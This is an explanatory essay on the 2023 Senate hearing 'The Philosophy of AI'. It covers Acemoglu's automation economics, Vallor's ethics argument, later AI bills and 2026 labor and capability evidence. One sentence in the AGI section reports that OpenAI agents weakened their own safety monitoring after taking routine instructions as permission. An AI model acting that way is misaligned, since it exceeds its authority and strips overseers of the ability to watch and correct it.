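# Acemoglu, Vallor and Hu at the Senate hearing "The Philosophy of AI" (November 2023)

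## How the hearing came about and how it ran

On 8 November 2023 the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing titled "The Philosophy of AI: Learning from History, Shaping Our Future". The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, had invited three witnesses to explain what their fields could contribute to governing AI: the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh, and the constitutional lawyer Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School in Virginia. Their diagnoses differed, but all three held that democracies can still decide what AI is for.

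ChatGPT, then a year old, had made the public familiar with generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Its maker, OpenAI, and several rivals were also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people across mental tasks. At the hearing, Acemoglu called the emphasis on general intelligence a chimera and a distraction from using digital technology to expand what people can do.

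On 30 October, nine days before the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. Vallor told the senators that Biden's order instructed agencies to start governing, auditing and monitoring their own uses of AI. Her remark appears in the fullest public account of the session, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* by the reporter Kelly Adkins (2023), which consists of a news story and a lightly edited transcript.

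### The committee and its earlier AI hearings

The committee oversees the federal government. Peters called it the Senate's "chief oversight body" in its *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), a review of its work in the two-year Congress that began in January 2023. The committee can question officials, request documents, investigate agencies and draft bills on how they buy and use technology. More than half of the AI tools in federal agencies come from commercial vendors, so the standards that government sets for its purchases can spread through the industry.

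Two members of the committee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, were working on a licensing regime for AI companies, but they were doing so in a Judiciary subcommittee. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which senators formed to supplement the committees' work, observed that AI does not fall neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. Other committees would have had to draft several of the witnesses' proposals, such as Acemoglu's tax on digital advertising and Hu's amendment to the Civil Rights Act. A hearing puts sworn testimony on the record but binds nobody. Changing the law normally requires a committee to approve a bill, both chambers to pass it and the president to sign it.

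Peters had already held three AI hearings that year. The first, on 8 March, covered risks and opportunities. According to the committee's printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Peters warned that even the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models arrive at their outputs. The session began with a dispute between Peters and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican standing in for Rand Paul, the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party). Johnson wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters insisted that witnesses come in person, and Johnson announced that no Republicans would attend.

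In early May Peters told a Fox News reporter that he also wanted to hear from people who think about ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, and that he would be "hesitant with regulation" until he had a full picture (Elkind, *Senate committee plans series of hearings on AI threats, opportunities*, 2023). The second hearing, on 16 May, was about AI in government. Lynne Parker, a former White House official for AI, recommended there that every agency appoint a "chief AI officer", according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Homeland Security Hearing on AI in Government* (2023).

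The third hearing, on 14 September, covered procurement and revealed a disagreement between Peters and Paul that hardly surfaced in November. Peters spoke of privacy, bias and the training of officials who buy AI. Paul feared the government itself. He argued that federal agencies were already pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech and would do so "even more ruthlessly" with AI (*Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, the committee's record of the session, 2024).

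### Three witnesses, three questions

In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, written for the November hearing, Peters (2023) asked for a deeper look at the country's history, values and democracy, and rejected "piecemeal policy alone" and isolated technological fixes.

Acemoglu's topic was history. Peters said the Industrial Revolution had brought mass production, and with it monopolies, child labor and the weapons of two world wars. He said trade unions and regulation had later kept industry in check, and he wanted to know what tools would do the same now. Acemoglu studies how technological change affects growth, prosperity and inequality, and he shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In his research, he attributes more than half of the increase in US inequality to automation, and he argued that AI could serve workers better than it was on course to do.

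Vallor spoke about ethics. Peters thought that AI tools carry the biases of the people who make them, and that lawmakers therefore had to decide which values they wanted to protect. He asked her to explain what values the tools embody and how they affect human character. Vallor directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures in Edinburgh and has worked on the ethics and politics of AI for more than a decade. At the hearing, she focused on self-governance, the capacity of people to reason and judge how to live.

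Peters assigned Hu the topic of constitutional rights, citing surveillance of vulnerable communities and the danger facial recognition poses to due process, the guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes someone's liberty or property. Hu directs William & Mary's Digital Democracy Lab and previously worked in the civil rights division of the Justice Department. Her research covers technology, civil rights and national security. She presented the committee with a choice between the law governing AI and AI governing the law.

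The witnesses took an oath, gave short opening statements and submitted longer written testimonies. Eight senators, who came and went during the hearing, spoke: the Democrats Peters, Blumenthal, Maggie Hassan, Laphonza Butler, Jon Ossoff and Jacky Rosen, and the Republicans Johnson and Hawley. Johnson, who had to leave early, thanked Peters for the hearing and doubted that "this dysfunctional place" would find the right answers. Hawley began with whistleblower allegations about the Department of Homeland Security, then turned to AI in hiring. Paul does not speak in the transcript. Adkins's news story calls Johnson the ranking member, but the committee's official witness list, *The Philosophy of AI* (2023), gives that title to Paul.

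Peters used his own time unusually, putting three broad questions to the whole panel and inviting the witnesses to talk to one another. He told them to ignore the clock, since they were "all professors". He asked whether unfettered innovation would solve our problems, what was missing from the debate on AI, and what one thing the government should do. The transcript wrongly attributes to Acemoglu Peters's remark about the clock, his question about what was missing, and Hu's answer to that question.

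The format gave the witnesses room to develop their arguments, and they often built on each other's points. It did little to test them.

### Would unfettered innovation solve our problems?

Peters's first question to the panel came closest to the philosophy in the hearing's title. He said many prominent people were promoting the idea that "unfettered technological innovation will solve all of our problems" and leave everyone better off, so we should just let it go and be happy with the result. He asked whether each of the witnesses agreed, why not if they didn't, and what lawmakers should be thinking about.

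"I completely disagree," Acemoglu replied, though he conceded that he knew of no evidence that humans had invented anything better than the market process for generating innovation, and he did not want central planners to replace it. He objected that a technology can develop in many ways, and that the profit motive sometimes favors the socially useful one and sometimes works against it. He later gave the example of classroom software, which can replace a teacher's grading or show the teacher which students need help. He therefore wanted democratic input and government expertise to help set the agenda for innovation at the start, in addition to rules on how people use the finished product. As precedent, he cited the U.S. government's leading role in antibiotics, computers, aerospace and the internet.

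Hu objected to the form of the reasoning, arguing that under a constitution good ends do not by themselves justify the means. She added that this is more tempting to forget when the ends are as attractive as better health or national security. She therefore wanted rules for AI that anticipate harm, whereas law usually reacts to harm that has already happened. One strength of her objection is that it would hold even if unfettered innovation did make everyone better off.

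Vallor began by observing that people now promise innovation but almost never promise progress, by which she meant measurable improvement in life expectancy, infant mortality, literacy, economic opportunity, the protection of rights and the like. A product needs only a market to count as innovation, and a company can create that market by rearranging social life so that nobody can opt out. She added that the United States has more advanced technology than any other country and yet has declined on many of these measures, which suggested to her that the link between technology and progress is breaking down. The distinction is a good one, but the evidence for the breakdown is thin. Life expectancy can fall for many reasons unrelated to software, and she offered no way to separate those causes from the effects of technology.

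No witness defended the view that Peters described. Peters named nobody, but Adkins noticed that the view resembled *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay published on 16 October, three weeks before the hearing. In it, Marc Andreessen argued that more technology will solve every material problem. He co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, so he has money at stake, but his case still deserves more consideration than it got that morning.

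Andreessen argues that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He thinks markets direct technology better than governments can, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and prices combine that knowledge better than any planning office could. To show that society shares the gains, he cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of its economic value while the other 98 percent goes to society. Workers benefit too, he argues, because wages in a market follow the worker's marginal productivity, which technology raises. He regards AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics,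 and he calls the deaths that a slowdown would fail to prevent "a form of murder". He also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology whose dangers it does not yet understand, and blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power.

Andreessen and Acemoglu agree that markets are a source of new ideas. They disagree about wages, where the manifesto's argument skips a step. Marginal productivity is what one additional worker adds to output. A factory that halves its staff and makes as many goods as before has doubled its output per worker, but an additional worker may now add less to output than before. Whether technology raises wages therefore depends on the kind of technology, which is Acemoglu's question. The Nordhaus figure has a similar gap, because it divides the gains between inventors and everyone else but doesn't show who among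 everyone else gets them.

The argument about delay is harder to dismiss, and nobody on the panel estimated what might be lost through caution. Vallor came closest in her opening statement, where she too brought up nuclear power. She said public backlash had limited its benefits, and feared the same would happen to AI if government failed to earn people's trust. People can disagree about whether nuclear power had too much regulation or too little good regulation, and neither Vallor nor Andreessen offered the historical evidence that would settle the question.

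Andreessen also calls it "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from us, but replies that abundance more than makes up for the loss. Vallor would not accept that trade, because she thinks the capacity to choose makes the other goods worth having. He could answer Hu that market exchange is a legitimate means, since buyer and seller both consent. That argument works for someone who buys a phone, but someone whom the police misidentify with facial recognition never agreed to anything.

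### What became of Peters's AI bills

Congress had enacted two of Peters's AI bills in 2022, before this hearing. They were the Advancing American AI Act, on the government's use of AI, and a measure to train the federal employees who buy it. Two of his 2023 bills were also in progress by November. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*, which would extend such training to federal managers, had received its committee report six days before the hearing. He had introduced the other, the AI LEAD Act, on 13 July, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2293* (2024). It would put a chief AI officer in every agency, an idea Parker had recommended at the May hearing two months earlier. The committee reported it to the full Senate in September 2024, and it lapsed there without a vote when the Congress ended in January 2025.

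The most ambitious bill came after the hearing. In June 2024 Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act. It would have required federal agencies to test and monitor AI before and after buying it, assess the impact of high-risk uses and, where appropriate, consult the communities affected. Contracts would have had to cover civil rights, privacy and the reporting of harm. The bill would also have banned agencies from using AI to infer emotions from faces or to run social scoring systems. On 31 July the committee approved it by eight votes to three, and every Republican present voted against it. It reached the Senate calendar on 16 December and also lapsed when the Congress ended less than three weeks later.

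Parts of that bill resemble what the witnesses wanted, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a connection. In its report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment* (2024), the committee justified the measure by citing automated systems that had harmed people. One had wrongly denied patients painkillers, and another had mistranslated an Afghan refugee's asylum claim. Neither the report's background section nor its legislative history mentions the November hearing. By the time the next Congress took up AI, Rand Paul was chairman and Peters was the ranking member.

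## Acemoglu on the direction of automation and the concentration of power

Acemoglu's case for steering innovation is based on a theory of wages that he developed largely with the economist Pascual Restrepo. The theory treats production as a collection of tasks. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines or algorithms, so output rises but firms need fewer workers per unit. Technology can also create new tasks that require people, which increases firms' need for workers. Most workers share in the growth when automation and new tasks arrive together, but if automation outpaces new tasks, output can rise while some groups lose pay.

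Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, gives Henry Ford's factories as an example of automation done well. Electrical machinery took over some manual and artisanal work, but the factories needed people for new technical jobs and for design, planning, inspection and quality control. Acemoglu thinks the same balance of automation and new work produced the broad wage growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Since about 1980, he argues, firms have used digital technology mainly to automate, and the real earnings of men with a high school education or less have fallen. He attributes more than half of the rise in US wage inequality to automation, and perhaps three quarters. He also attributes to it 80 percent of the rise in the college wage premium, the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. He thinks offshoring and Chinese imports played smaller roles.

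New kinds of work continued to appear after 1980, however. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in skilled factory and office jobs. Afterwards it shifted toward professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree that displaced factory workers and clerks did not have. So it matters who can do the new tasks, as well as how many there are.

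Acemoglu admits that this may have been unavoidable, if computers were better at automating work than at creating it. He thinks it more likely that firms neglected other uses. As evidence, he points to countries whose institutions encouraged more pro-worker technology and to the disappointing productivity gains from computers. Neither point is conclusive, and productivity in particular can disappoint for many reasons. But his policy case requires that computers could have developed differently, because a government can redirect a technology only if other directions are possible.

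### Measuring a lost task

Nobody keeps a count of the tasks that machines take over, so the size of the effect has to come from indirect evidence. The glossary in Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"*, defines the task displacement of a group of workers, *g*, as a sum over industries, *i*. In simpler notation:

TD(g) = Σ w(g,i) × [r(g,i) ÷ r(i)] × d(i)

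The term w(g,i) is the share of the group's wages earned in industry *i*. The ratio in brackets is the share of the group's wages in that industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by the same share for the whole industry. The last term, d(i), is the percentage decline in the industry's labor share, the part of its value added that goes to workers.

Suppose that labor's share falls by 20 percent in car making and doesn't change elsewhere. Men without degrees earn half their wages in car making, and 60 percent of those wages come from routine jobs, which is 1.5 times the industry's 40 percent. Their displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.20, or 15 percent. Graduates earn a tenth of their wages in car making, and 20 percent of those wages come from routine jobs, which is half the industry's figure, so their displacement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 1 percent. The economists made this calculation for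 some 500 groups, defined by characteristics such as sex, age and education, and found that pay between 1980 and 2016 did worse in groups with more displacement.

Labor's share can also fall without automation, for example when a company gains market power, raises its prices and keeps the extra revenue as profit. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the calculation using only the part of the decline predicted by measures of automation, such as robots and software. They also controlled for market concentration, imports and union decline, and the pattern held.

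That is a good reply, but two limits remain. The formula assumes that people in routine jobs bear the loss, without measuring whether they lost tasks. The comparison between groups also measures only relative pay, so if automation made goods cheaper and raised everyone's real wage by 5 percent, the comparison would not show it. Restrepo later surveyed the empirical literature and found "wide qualitative support" for the task models he helped to build, which is a more modest claim than attributing three quarters of the rise in inequality to automation.

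### Did Britain's workers wait a hundred years?

Acemoglu told the senators that the first 100 years of the Industrial Revolution were "simply awful" for working people. Real incomes stagnated, hours lengthened and health worsened until about 1850, when technology turned toward raising workers' productivity, helped by the vote, legal trade unions and public health.

Economic historians have argued over those dates for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983), in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution*, found that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, used new data on earnings and prices to estimate that the average working-class family's living standard improved by less than 15 percent from the 1780s to the 1850s. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, found that output per worker rose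 by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent, and that wages caught up afterward.

Feinstein and Allen support Acemoglu on the long stagnation, and so does the fall in handloom weavers' earnings, which dropped by two thirds in the early nineteenth century. The evidence for his explanation of the recovery is weaker. Allen thinks that the new industries first needed capital, which pushed up profits, and that wages rose once investors had saved and built enough of it. If he is right, nobody had to redirect technology for wages to rise. The timing is also a problem for Acemoglu's explanation, because Allen's turning point comes around 1840, while most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Reform surely improved workers' lives, but Britain's history does not establish that it caused the rise in wages.

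### From advertising to democracy

The other half of Acemoglu's testimony was about power. Most large digital platforms make their money from personalized advertising, which earns more the longer people stay, so platforms favor provocative material that holds attention. They also gather data that no newcomer can match. Acemoglu told Senator Hassan that investors will fund such a company through years of losses while it captures the market, which shuts out businesses that would rely on subscriptions or donations.

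AI adds computing power to the things that a few firms control. When Senator Ossoff asked about this, Acemoglu said that scarce data and computing power could let a handful of companies set the agenda for the whole field. He said the large technology companies had bought dozens of rivals over the previous decade and had often sidelined the rivals' technologies. AI companies also fund the leading university scientists, so academics have little reason to pursue a different kind of AI.

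He thought this could weaken democracy in two ways. The first is through inequality. American areas that lost jobs to Chinese imports became more polarized, as did places where robots reduced employment, and his own research across countries finds that high inequality lowers support for democracy. The second is through control of information, and his examples ranged from the book burnings of China's Qin dynasty to Father Coughlin's radio broadcasts in the 1930s. He also worried about private control of information, though he conceded that its political consequences were "poorly understood".

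The evidence linking lost jobs to polarization is fairly strong, but the evidence on algorithms is more mixed than Acemoglu's testimony suggested. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not measurably change. Three months is short, and an experiment on individuals cannot show what happens when a whole society changes its feed, but the result counts against the idea that a different ranking would quickly calm people down.

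Acemoglu did not claim to know whether open-source models would limit the power of the largest AI companies. Three years later, the evidence is still mixed. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, but Chinese developers release models that are only some months behind and that anyone can download and run.

### The electrician and the teacher

Senator Blumenthal asked Acemoglu to "make it real". Acemoglu started with classroom software that would follow a lesson in real time and suggest that the teacher take two or three struggling pupils aside and present the material differently. Giving systematic individual help would be a new task for teachers who now address 30 children at once. Schools would also need more and better-trained teachers, so the example depends on budgets at least as much as on software.

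In Acemoglu's example, an electrician at a house finds a rare fault and has to leave to do research or fetch a colleague. An AI tool could draw on similar cases that other electricians have solved and recommend a repair on the spot. He said the tool would also reduce inequality, because it would help electricians with middling skills the most and the best ones only a little.

Blumenthal had read that between 3 and 27 percent of AI systems' answers were made up, depending on the system. He hoped the electrician would get the more accurate version, "because they'll be fired." Acemoglu agreed that nobody could use ChatGPT for this as it stood, but called the problem "very easy to deal with." He said companies had trained their models on Reddit and the rest of the internet to make them sound human, and that training them on reliable information would make their answers much more reliable.

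That was too optimistic. Better data helps, but a language model produces likely text, and it can combine true statements into a false one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue that models would make such errors even after training on error-free data, and that standard tests make the problem worse by rewarding a guess over "I don't know". Acemoglu and colleagues now have a better answer. A tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert, but it can be useful with some flaws if it only advises one, like a stethoscope. The expert still has to know when to overrule it, and Acemoglu told Senator Hawley at the hearing that doctors often do not know how to evaluate AI recommendations.

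Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment and services company, has built a version of the electrician's tool. It summarizes sensor data and drafts maintenance recommendations, which an engineer then corrects. Engineers reportedly finish their reports in half the time. There are no wage data, and faster reports could lead to either more ambitious work or fewer engineers. Acemoglu and his coauthors are helping to develop the teacher's tool, which does not exist yet, and plan a first trial in an Indian state.

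The 2026 paper also complicates what he told Blumenthal. It sorts technologies into five kinds and describes only the kind that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Fiber-optic cabling, for example, gave electricians new systems to install. Tools that let less expert people do experts' work are in another category, with both winners and losers, because they weaken the experts' position. The equalizing effect that Acemoglu praised in 2023 falls largely into that category.

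The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that after reading the paper he still does not know what pro-worker AI is. One of the paper's comparisons gives him some support. It is between an assistant that guides custodians with disabilities through their work and checks the result by camera, and Amazon's app for delivery drivers, which also directs and monitors workers. The authors guess that the technology is much the same and say the difference lies in the intention. That may be true, but a government that wants to subsidize one and discourage the other would have to judge how employers will use a product after they buy it.

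### Six remedies and what became of them

When Peters asked for one thing the government should do, Acemoglu chose a new federal agency to fund pro-worker and pro-citizen AI. He modeled it on the National Institutes of Health, which combines expertise with research money. Congress has not created one. The 2026 paper proposes something smaller, a consultative AI division to support other agencies, along with research grants and prize competitions. It argues that the federal government has the most leverage in health care and education, where public money already pays many of the bills.

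Acemoglu's tax proposal concerns the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment. He estimates that firms and workers together pay 25 to 30 percent in tax on labor, while firms and investors pay about 5 percent on equipment and computers. If a worker would do a job for $100 and the tax is added to that, the firm pays $125 to $130. A machine that costs $119 before tax costs about $125 after it, and one that costs $124 costs about $130. The machine can therefore cost 19 to 24 percent more than the worker before tax and still be no more expensive for the firm. If the rates are shares of the total payment instead, the range is 27 to 36 percent. A firm that chooses a $115 machine over a $100 worker saves money, but the economy spends $15 more than the job required.

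Equal rates would remove that distortion but would not by themselves favor pro-worker technology, because they would treat the electrician's diagnostic tool like any other equipment. Cutting payroll taxes would take money from Social Security and Medicare unless Congress replaced it, and higher taxes on capital could discourage investment that raises wages.

Congress did the opposite. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. The 2017 tax law had also allowed this, but the share they could deduct had been shrinking since 2023. The new law also gave some workers temporary income tax deductions for tips and overtime, but did not change payroll taxes.

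Acemoglu wanted people to have legal rights that would let them sell the data they create. He told Ossoff that individual ownership would not work well because, if a company needs pictures of cats, millions of people can supply them and will undercut one another until the price is close to nothing. Writers or artists who owned their data collectively could bargain. He preferred this to a fiduciary model, under which companies would owe duties of care to the people whose data they hold, though he said nobody yet knew which would work best. Congress has passed no such law, and the dispute has moved to the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so the settlement compensates authors for the piracy and does not give them a right to be paid for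 training. Acemoglu and colleagues have since raised the same concern about employees whose recorded work is used to train the system that replaces them.

Acemoglu proposed a tax on digital advertising to make manipulation less profitable and leave room for services such as Wikipedia. The United States has no federal tax of this kind. Maryland has had one since 2022 and has spent years defending it in court. Canada dropped its broader tax on digital services in 2025 under pressure from Trump. The 2026 paper, which is about work, does not include the advertising tax among its nine policies.

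Acemoglu also suggested that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulate workplace surveillance. The agency has issued no such rule. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. The 2026 paper repeats Acemoglu's proposal and describes a call center company in Colombia whose software monitors employees in their homes and sends managers screenshots when an employee eats at their desk or looks at a phone.

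Antitrust has moved furthest, though the cases were under way before the hearing. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the online advertising market. Meta won its case in November 2025, when a judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had preserved a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The data-sharing order comes closest to what Acemoglu wanted, because it treats data as a barrier to competition.

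### Were graduates the most exposed?

Senator Johnson thought that AI threatened college graduates most, because machines learn their kind of work quickly while employers cannot find enough tradespeople. Acemoglu doubted this, saying that people had also expected earlier technologies to automate white-collar work, but those technologies had ended up hitting lower-paid jobs. Even if AI displaced people in IT security or advertising, they would compete for lower-level office jobs and shift the burden to workers with less education.

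So far the job numbers look more like Johnson's forecast. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

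The report names AI as a possible cause, and its method cannot show more than that. It measures a shortfall against a trend, and anything that changed the trend could be responsible, including higher interest rates and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. Also, not all white-collar workers are graduates.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Because they compared occupations within the same firm, a firm's general troubles cannot explain the result, though a slump specific to junior programmers could. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish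 workers to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, so we can learn little from them about the effects of the far more capable systems of 2026.

Johnson was probably right about where the first losses would fall. Acemoglu's prediction that they would then spread to the wages of less educated workers is still untested, because none of these studies follows graduates into the jobs they took instead. His view has also shifted, and in the 2026 paper he expects AI to automate many core roles in marketing, translation, coding and medical diagnosis, which is mostly white-collar work.

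### Is AGI still decades away?

In 2023 Acemoglu wrote that AGI was not feasible within the next several decades. In February 2026 he and his coauthors still called it "distant", but said they could not definitively reject the opposite view. They also wrote that AI was not ready to automate most expert work, because the stakes were too high and the decisions too nuanced.

That judgment quickly became outdated. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to a day each. It got 49 right. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that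 its diagnostic system was right on 83 percent of very hard simulated medical cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials.

None of this amounts to AGI, because it covers only some mental tasks. There is also support for his doubts about trusting AI to act alone. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Other experts also expect AGI to take decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. But the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the results of the summer and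 autumn, and confidence that AGI is decades away is much harder to justify now than it was in 2023.

Acemoglu and his coauthors reply that it would be foolish to treat AGI as certain, and that society should prepare for several futures. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve a difficulty in the theory, which is that new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. If an AI system can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, inventing more tasks will not restore wages, and the main issue will be who owns the machines.

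## Vallor on AI, human values and the capacity for self-government

Acemoglu wanted governments to help choose what AI does for workers. Shannon Vallor worried that people were losing confidence in their ability to make such choices. In her written testimony, Vallor (2023) connects that worry to a principle about power and compares the two to the sides of a Möbius strip, which form a single surface.

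Vallor starts from the principle that free people should not have to live under a power that shapes their basic liberties and opportunities unless they have a say in it, can see it and can hold it to account. She argues that AI is increasingly such a power, so democracies must govern it. Only AI that affects those liberties and opportunities needs this special legitimacy, such as a program that helps a judge decide on bail, but not one that restores old photographs. Governing can mean legislation, professional standards or shared norms. She thinks authorities more often fail to use the rules they have than lack rules altogether.

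Her argument resembles one from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that someone with a kind master is still unfree because the master could act differently tomorrow. Her argument would therefore apply even to an AI system that made good decisions. It is hard to decide which systems have this kind of power over people, because some, such as chatbots, are optional, while a defendant cannot refuse a bail score.

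The problem also involves people's confidence that they can govern themselves. Business leaders and scientists tell the public that machines will soon be wiser than people, and many citizens already doubt that their neighbors can reason. Vallor fears that they will hand the hard decisions to machines and stop believing that they can govern anything, including AI. She cites the same fear in Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1954 against handing moral responsibility to machines. She does not say that AI caused the decline of faith in democracy, and she notes that young people blame politicians who fail to work together.

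### The mirror

According to Adkins's transcript, when Peters asked how AI changes values, Vallor compared AI systems to a mirror because people train them on records of past behavior and judgment. She warned that when people consult this mirror to learn what they value, it reflects old prejudices and priorities.

Suppose a company has mostly hired men. A model trained on its records may rank male applicants higher, and managers may treat the ranking as a neutral measure of merit. If they follow it, their decisions become training data for the next model, and the company keeps favoring men without ever having decided that it valued them more.

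The mirror metaphor leaves out developers, who deliberately train chatbots to reject some of the prejudices in their data. Vallor told Senator Butler that AI can also help to find and reduce bias. So a modern chatbot reflects its maker's choices as well as society's past. This weakens the claim that AI only returns old patterns, but it strengthens Vallor's argument about power, because a few companies make those choices for millions of users.

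### What Altman and Bengio wrote

Vallor's main examples of leaders who belittle human judgment include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. She is unfair to both, and more so to Bengio.

According to Vallor, Altman was confident that humans are merely the "biological bootloader" for an intelligence that will exceed ours in wisdom as well as computing power. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. Altman used the phrase in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post that doesn't mention wisdom. The phrase described one of two possible futures, in which humans start digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". In the other, humans find a way to merge with it. Altman thought a merge was probably the best case and asked for worldwide coordination.

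Altman's post does, however, support Vallor's broader complaint that talk of inevitability discourages people from governing. He wrote that superhuman AI "is going to happen" unless we destroy ourselves first, and that the process probably could not be stopped. He has since softened his language, and The Nation (2026) contrasted the post with his newer wish to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

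Vallor also reports Bengio as saying that superhuman AI may already exist, because he calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Those words are Bengio's working definition in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023. His position there is close to the opposite of the one she attributes to him, since he describes existing systems as "not superhuman" and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence to arrive.

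She objects that his definition reduces a human being to an underperforming completer of tasks. But someone can compare people and machines on tasks without thinking that completing tasks is all there is to being human. The objection works better against OpenAI, which she says redefined AGI in terms of "economically valuable tasks", because a company's definition of its goal affects what it builds.

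Bengio is close to Vallor on democracy. Journal of Democracy's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy* quotes his warning that a few people controlling superhuman AI would be "a blatant contradiction" of democratic principle.

### Does relying on AI change people's judgment?

Vallor cites philosophers and novelists to support her claim about confidence, but no experiments. Later research suggests that AI often makes people too confident. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points above the norm for people working without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4.

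One reason may be that a fluent explanation feels like understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which longer explanations made users more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence can also lead people to use AI too little. In another study in the review, with 249 participants, those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

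Her fear that people will stop exercising judgment has better support. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers were describing their own thinking, and the causation could run either way. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds reports of small-to-moderate declines in the accuracy of people's judgment when they routinely hand work to AI and rarely check themselves.

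None of this research measures whether people trust voters and legislatures less after years of using AI, the question that matters most to Vallor's argument. Someone can overrate their own grasp of a logic problem and still have no confidence in Congress. The evidence supports a loss of practice in judging, but a loss of political confidence is still conjecture.

### Who should hold the leash?

Vallor argues that companies follow the incentives that law and markets give them, and that legislators have neglected those incentives for decades. She compares this to a dog chasing a child on a bicycle, for which she blames the owner who did not leash it. Nobody would let a drug company release a heart medicine in "beta" without independent tests. Yet the robotaxi company Cruise tested its cars on public roads until California suspended its service in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

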